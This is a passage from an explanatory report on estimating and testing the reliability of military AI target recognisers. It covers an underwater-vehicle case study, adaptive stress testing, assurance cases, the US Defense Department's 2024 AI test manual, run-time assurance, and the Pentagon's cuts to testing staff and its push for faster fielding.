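*Adversarial training* trains a network on images that a program has altered to cause mistakes. It made the network worse on ordinary photographs but much better on slightly altered ones. Which network is more reliable in use depends on how real images vary. Dong and colleagues assume that every small alteration within a cell is equally likely, whereas real changes in light or water affect many pixels together. That assumption needs checking before anyone uses the last column to choose a network for a camera at sea.

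### The simulated underwater vehicle

The main case study uses a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle. Its mission is to follow a route, inspect objects without touching them and return to a docking cage. It uses the YOLOv3 network to detect six kinds of object in its camera images: pipes, gas tanks, gas canisters, oil barrels, floating balls and the docking cage. Dong and colleagues collected the training images in a large simulated pool and ran the tests in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank. This is better than testing in the training pool, although the same simulator produced both environments.

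With ordinary training, the network's mean average precision across the six kinds of object was 0.92 on test images. Adversarial training lowered it to 0.85 but also reduced the estimated failure probability, so Dong and colleagues count it as an improvement in reliability. Average precision for the docking cage fell further, from 0.91 to 0.71. A vehicle that can't find its cage may not return, so an operator could reasonably prefer the ordinarily trained network despite its higher estimated failure probability.

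Dong and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced its average score from 0.99 to 0.80, and its score for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. They warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

The UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, funded the work through a project on safety arguments for underwater vehicles that use machine learning, and two of the authors work there. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the European Union also funded parts of it. The vehicle is meant for jobs such as inspecting pipelines and wind-farm cables, so the study doesn't provide a failure rate for any military system, though it shows how a navy could calculate one.

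### Searching for the likeliest failure

Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to estimate reliability from testing to find as many failures as possible. *Adaptive stress testing* is the second kind. A learning algorithm controls the random events in a simulation and searches for the most likely sequence that makes the system fail.

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method for ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored as a successor to TCAS. TCAS tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand, but for ACAS X a computer calculated the best advice for each situation from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, and designers stored that advice in a large table.

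The failure of interest is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation produces few of these, so the search works as follows:

1. At each step of a simulated encounter, the algorithm chooses the random events, such as a sudden climb by one of the aircraft.
2. It receives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability of those events. Unlikely events lower the score more than likely ones.
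3. If the encounter ends without a near collision, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.
4. Over many encounters, it learns which choices lead to higher scores.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision gets the best score. The penalty in the third step guides the algorithm towards a near collision. The algorithm doesn't need access to the inner workings of ACAS X, so engineers can use the same approach on a neural network or on a supplier's secret software.

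The search found near collisions involving a prototype of ACAS X, and engineers could then replay and examine them. Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. A navy could compare a retrained mine recogniser with its predecessor in the same way.

Finding a failure does not show how often the system fails. Suppose an encounter has 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a sudden manoeuvre, and three or more manoeuvres cause a near collision. The most likely single sequence leading to a near collision has a probability of 0.01^3 × 0.99^17, or about 8 in 10 million. But there are 1,140 ways to place three manoeuvres in 20 steps, and the total probability of three or more is about 1 in 1,000. An engineer who used the probability of that single sequence as the failure rate would underestimate the true rate by a factor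 of about 1,200.

Counting the failures that the search finds is no better. If it produces 50 near collisions in 100 runs, the 50% figure does not estimate the rate in real flights, because the algorithm steered the runs toward near collisions. If it finds none, the rule of three does not apply, because the runs are not a random sample. The algorithm may have got stuck in one part of the simulation.

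The two kinds of testing work well together. Engineers can use the failures found by the search to identify which random events matter, then use importance sampling to make those events more common and correct for the change when estimating the probability of failure. But if the search has found only one of two ways to fail, the engineers may build their sampling around that one and get an estimate that is far too low.

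### Unknown profiles and incomplete simulators

The operational profile is the weakest part of any such estimate for a weapon or military sensor. Peacetime recordings don't show how often each condition will occur in war, and an enemy will try to create more of the conditions in which the system is most likely to fail. In the underwater vehicle example, raising the share of half-buried objects from 0.1% to 1% increases the total failure probability from 0.00039 to 0.0022, and raising it to 5% increases the probability to about 0.01.

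Testers can report the failure rate of each cell along with the total. A commander can then see that the vehicle makes fewer than one error in 1,000 images only if less than about 0.4% of the images show half-buried objects. If the enemy can choose conditions freely, the relevant figure is the worst cell's failure rate, 20%. This figure is also a better guide for developers because it shows which weakness an enemy would look for.

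Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile during operation and watching for sudden changes. If the share of half-buried objects rose from 0.1% to 1%, about ten would appear in 1,000 images instead of one, which is enough to notice. The software would have to recognise that an object is half buried even when it cannot identify the object.

A harder objection is that cells and simulators contain only what somebody thought to include, and few people would have thought of the clouds that probably caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. More broadly, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) write in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that validating operational design domains, the sets of conditions for which engineers design a system, is an open research question.

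The *Good–Turing estimate* partly addresses this problem. It estimates the chance that the next input is of a new kind as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. Suppose analysts sort 5,000 underwater images by conditions and find 12 kinds that appear only once. About 0.24% of future images should then show a new kind of condition. If the testers assume that the vehicle fails on all of those images, they have to add 0.0024 to its failure probability, an increase of about six times the original total of 0.00039.

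The estimate may be too pessimistic, because a good recogniser will handle some new conditions correctly. It may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that future images will come from the same waters and kind of mission. But it quantifies a risk that the original total left out.

Real trials are still needed to check the simulator, as they are for models of missile defence. Dong and colleagues say that simulated evidence requires wide coverage of scenarios, at least some real-world tests and a justification of the simulator's fidelity.

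### Assurance cases and the search for guarantees

An *assurance case* sets out the reasons to believe that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with an argument and evidence. British regulators require such cases for nuclear installations. The format makes assumptions easier to challenge, because each one needs its own justification.

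For the underwater vehicle, the main claim might be that it hits an object on fewer than one mission in 10,000. Suppose each mission includes 20 encounters with objects, and a separate sonar prevents a collision in 90% of the encounters where the camera software makes an error. If every remaining error causes a collision, the software may fail in at most

0.0001 / (20 × 0.1) = 0.00005

of encounters. The total in the earlier example was 0.00039, nearly eight times too high. The developers could improve the recogniser, add another safeguard or argue for a less demanding limit. They would also have to show that the sonar works as well when the camera fails as at other times, because a half-buried object may be hard for both.

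Choosing the limit is itself difficult. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but note that data on their past accidents may be lacking. They urge companies to start collecting it.

An assurance case can also look more certain than it is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so cases should treat confidence formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure on the next use is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the expert's 1% doubt, so checking the expert's assumptions would help more than lowering the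 claimed failure rate.

Some researchers want to replace part of this judgement with proof. Designers of a version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft compressed its table into small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that these networks satisfied several stated rules for every input in a given range. Testing could not have covered every input. But each network took only five numbers as input, compared with the 196,608 in one image from the simulated underwater vehicle.

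The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is looking for guarantees that would apply more widely. Its Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme, announced in 2024, funds research into mathematical guarantees of what AI models can do. Its SABER programme, opened to bidders in 2025, aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems to find their weaknesses. The Pentagon needs both the first programme, which is like estimating a failure rate, and the second, which is like searching for failures.

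Even a correct proof would cover only the conditions written into it. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software proofs in 1993, and it applies more strongly to sensors, because engineers find it hard to describe the sea or a battlefield mathematically. A proof that no small change in pixel brightness can alter a recogniser's output would not show that the recogniser can identify a mine covered in weed.

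## The US military's test rules for AI and how they are applied

Official rules determine which evidence a military programme has to produce. The main American rules on testing AI date from 2024 and 2025 and call for some things the Knifefish test lacked, such as test examples unlike the training data. Since then the Pentagon has cut the staff who check such evidence and set up a board that can waive some of the rules.

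### Who tests what

The company that builds a system tests it first. Government teams run developmental tests while the design can still change, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees these tests for the largest programmes. Each armed service has its own agency that runs operational tests. DOT&E approves the operational test plans of programmes on its oversight list and reports the results to Congress. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues general guidance on testing AI.

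Federal law bars major programmes from going beyond low-rate production until they have completed an initial operational test. The law does not require a good result, so the Navy was able to approve full production of a fighter's infrared sensor that DOT&E had judged unsuitable.

### The 2024 manual

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

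| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how learning is going and adjusting the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes, shared with testers |
| Independent test | Judging performance in operational conditions | No |

The first three sets may all come from the same population, so a model can do well on them by learning shortcuts that work on all three. The independent set has to represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and it should allow for faulty inputs. It must have "no common instance" with the other sets. Read literally, this bans identical images but not near-duplicates. The random split of the ATRNet-STAR radar images would meet this requirement, although about 97% of its test images have a close counterpart in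 the training set.

Withholding data also protects a test only while developers learn little from the results. Suppose they submit 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and testers score them all on the same 200 hidden images. The best score will be about 94% on average, purely by luck. Under the manual, the independent dataset should grow over time, which helps if testers use the new images for the final score.

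Testers also have to define what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test data include the combinations of conditions found in real operations. One method it lists is combinatorial testing. If a sonar test varies five conditions, such as seabed and depth, and each has four settings, there are 4^5, or 1,024, combinations. Testers can cover every pair of settings from different conditions with 16 well-chosen trials, and every group of three with 64.

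A combinatorial test plan finds faults that need two or three conditions at once, but the loss of the British Tornado in 2003 involved at least four: a silent transponder, missing backup codes, a flight path that matched a missile's, and an air-defense battery with poor communications. Combinatorial coverage also doesn't measure how often a fault occurs, because one trial of a combination gives almost no information about its failure rate.

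The manual requires test strategies to include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Testers can connect real equipment to simulated surroundings, or simulate the equipment and its users as well. They must validate the simulation, concentrating on how faithfully it represents the system and its environment.

The rules still apply after a system enters service. Each programme needs a monitoring plan and criteria for when to test again. Test organisations have to support alerts, ways to switch the system off, and a return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. They also have to detect data drift, a change in the inputs that a system receives. Software can detect drift, such as more snow in a camera's pictures, without being given the correct answer for each picture, but measuring whether errors have increased requires pictures with known answers, which someone has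 to keep supplying.

The manual does not set a maximum failure rate. Each programme has to define its own performance requirements, and testers have to quantify risks "where possible". A single limit for all systems would make little sense, because a missed mine and a badly sorted photograph have very different consequences. But a programme could follow the manual by reporting accuracy, precision and recall, and still not state an upper bound on its rare failures. Programmes could be required to state that bound and its confidence level without all having to meet the same limit.

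The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It covers most target recognisers, because they learn from labelled examples. But a recogniser may now pass its detections to a language model. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven system to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site. The manual's procedures would apply to the image recogniser in such a chain but not to the language model that ranks its output.

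The manual may change. In March 2026 DOT&E announced that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals, but it did not single out the AI manual or say which procedures would change.

### The developmental test guidebook

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook advises teams that run developmental tests. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can alter those outputs, and developers keep changing the system. The office behind the guidebook says more mildly on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that such testing "has become challenging".

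Good results from an AI system in some conditions are only weak evidence of how it will perform in the conditions between them. This is a more serious problem than being unable to test every input, which is also impossible with ordinary software.

The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start, partly so that they can object to requirements nobody could check. For example, a contract might demand a classifier that misses fewer than one mine in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 30,000 test mines without a miss. The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish some properties of a system.

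The book leaves out systems whose only AI is hand-written rules, on the grounds that they are "just software" that standard methods can test. That is reasonable for a book about machine learning. But the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Patriot shootdowns both came from hand-written rules, so the standard methods also need to be good at finding rare failures.

### Run-time assurance

If testers can't show that a learned component is safe, designers can limit the harm it does. The guidebook includes a design for this called *run-time assurance*, which works as follows:

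1. A complex controller, often a learned one, runs the system in normal use.
2. A monitor checks whether the system is approaching a limit that it must not cross.
3. If it is, a switch hands control to a simple controller that engineers have tested thoroughly.
4. The simple controller brings the system back to safety, and the complex one may then resume.

Consider a learned program that steers an underwater vehicle at 2 metres per second. The simple controller only brakes, at 0.5 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to react. The vehicle then needs

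2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 0.5) = 5 metres

to stop. If the sonar that measures distance can be wrong by up to a metre, the switch has to happen at least 6 metres from an obstacle. Engineers still have to test the sonar, the monitor, the switch and the brakes, but they no longer have to show that the learned program never steers at a rock. A larger margin would be safer still, though the brakes would interrupt more inspections.

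Run-time assurance works for controlling a vehicle when distance is easy to measure and stopping is safe. Target recognition often has neither advantage. No simple instrument can detect that a recogniser has mistaken a truck for a missile launcher, and the safe response may be unclear. A mine-hunting system can treat every doubtful object as a mine, though this requires many more dives. A Patriot battery has no safe default, because people can die whether it fires or holds fire. Run-time assurance is therefore less useful for identifying targets than for controlling vehicles, unless the monitor has independent information, such as the sensor's viewing angle.

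### Fewer testers and a strategy based on speed

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff by roughly half and allowed seven days for the change, according to War on the Rocks. The office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The services can still test those programmes, but DOT&E no longer approves their operational test plans. The public may also learn less about testing, since the account of Knifefish's limited testing came from a DOT&E report.

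DOT&E plans to do more testing with fewer resources. It wants to use data from a system's whole life, including contractors' tests and early operations, and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. It also wants programmes to build diagnostics into their software, so that problems show up sooner. Combining tests could avoid much duplicated work. For AI, though, testers would still have to withhold their test datasets from developers, because a dataset that developers can see during joint testing is no longer independent.

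A new AI strategy increased the pressure for speed in January 2026. Hegseth signed it as head of the renamed Department of War (2026). The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing and other areas as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

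The board cannot waive the legal requirement to run an operational test of a major programme. The rule on withheld data, however, is in the manual, which is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive it. A programme could then run the legally required test on images the developers had already seen.

The board belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office also oversees developmental testing. GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) explains that the same under secretary has been in charge of the CDAO since August 2025. One official can therefore quickly settle disputes between speed and testing, but has less independence in judging the result. According to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the department renamed the CDAO in November.

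Another aim of the strategy is to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This deadline applies mainly to commercial models, not to a navy's sonar classifier, but it leaves little time for testing. Running one live trial an hour, day and night, would give 720 trials in 30 days. Even if all of them succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Automated tests on recorded data would allow far more trials, but the recordings might not represent real use.

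The memo calls for monthly figures on how fast projects deploy AI, and for measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions. Those measures will influence future funding. Heavy use is a poor sign of reliability, because people may rely on a recogniser that gives wrong answers with high confidence until someone checks them. A good measure of mission impact could correct for this, but only if it counts the targets the system missed.

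### What the auditors found

GAO reports that the Pentagon had 378 AI projects, or "use cases", as of February 2026. GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the military services and Special Operations Command, about one project each. Several of these projects involve target recognition. The Army plans to put AI on the sensors of its future XM30 fighting vehicle to find and track drones, and the Navy is adding target recognition to uncrewed vessels, according to *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a Russian-language news account from Report.

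EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven of the ten officials said someone would continuously check their system's outputs, while the other three did not know about monitoring after deployment. Six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy, so it can't show the strategy's effects.

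GAO warns that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Even if it had picked them at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65% of all projects. An official on an early-stage project might also reasonably not know. But the manual puts the monitoring plan in the test strategy, which a programme writes long before fielding, so "don't know" would be a worrying answer for a mature project.

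The Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and the Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's audit. The manual requires programme managers to give testers access to training data and technical specifications. If a contract does not secure that access, testers can't tell whether their own images resemble the ones used in training.

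The office that would help with such problems had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April 2026. The council where officials share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its organisers were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but as of 22 October it had done neither, KJZZ reports.

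### British, NATO and European rules

Unlike the American manual, the UK's main rulebook, *Dependable AI in Defence* (JSP 936), ties the confidence that a project must demonstrate to the risk of failure. For example, to show that a classifier misses fewer than 5% of mines, the classifier must find 45 mines in a row for 90% confidence and 90 in a row for 99%. A project that follows the British rule has to choose and defend one of these levels.

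NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes reliability among its principles for responsible use. Its wording is close to the American definition, and it also gives no number. For certification, the strategy relies on existing NATO or national procedures.

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. For high-risk civil systems, it requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions and to monitor performance after sale. A European defence ministry could adopt the same duties voluntarily.

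### Speed against testing

Officials who want faster fielding argue that delay also causes deaths. While a better recogniser waits for approval, crews keep using a worse one or none, and the enemy keeps changing its tactics. The January strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it calls for feedback from operators within days. Some delays have little to do with safety in combat. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks, which criticises the Pentagon's lack of testing but agrees that removing many of the old barriers was overdue.

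Field use can also provide evidence that no test range can, because it involves a real enemy and the real mix of conditions, and it produces a lot of data. If 100 vehicles each process 1,000 images a day, they process three million in a month. If the images were independent and none led to an error, that would be enough to show a failure rate below one in a million. Knifefish's 12 missions near Boston were far too few to show a rate that low.

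Developers can identify the software's errors in field data only if someone knows what was actually there. Divers and analysts mostly check objects that the software has reported, so developers learn much more about false alarms than about missed mines.

Critics add that early failures can undo the gains from speed. War on the Rocks argues that skipping evaluation may eventually slow adoption, because operators stop using systems they don't trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", and that good testing helps operators understand a system's limits. Three Democratic senators wrote in September 2026 that the Pentagon might be putting adoption ahead of governance. A fast update can also spread the same fault to every ship within a month.

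To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose a navy's current recogniser misses 20% of mines. A retrained version has a 90% chance of missing 5%, but a 10% chance of missing 60% because something went wrong in training. The navy's vehicles pass ten mines a week for 26 weeks.

| Policy | Average number of mines missed, out of 260 |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version while testing for 26 weeks | 52 |
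| Field the new version at once | 27 |
| Test for two weeks on 20 dummy mines, then field it if it finds at least 17 | 20 |

The long test is the worst choice here, which supports the officials' case. The short test is the best because it almost always catches the bad version and delays the good one by only two weeks. However, the table assumes that crews never notice a bad version in the field. If they noticed and went back to the old version within about eight weeks, fielding the new one at once would do as well as the short test or better. It is plausible that crews would respond that quickly to false alarms, but much less plausible that they would do so for missed mines.

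The short test offers almost no protection against rare failures, because a version that misses one mine type in 1,000 would nearly always pass it. Such a version would probably pass the 26-week test too. Both sides therefore need evidence from the field, and differential testing, which the manual lists, is a safer way to collect some of it. This method compares similar programs and treats disagreements as possible faults. A navy could run a new recogniser silently alongside the old one on real missions and have analysts check the images on which they differ. If the two disagreed on 1% of 100,000 images a day, analysts would have 1,000 to check each day. The comparison would still not reveal mines that both versions miss.

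Published results would help settle how well fast fielding works. The January strategy called for first demonstrations of its priority projects by July 2026, but the department missed that deadline and has not commented on their status, according to War on the Rocks. The latest public comparison for Maven's recognition software dates from 2024, before the war in which commanders relied on the software to help choose targets.
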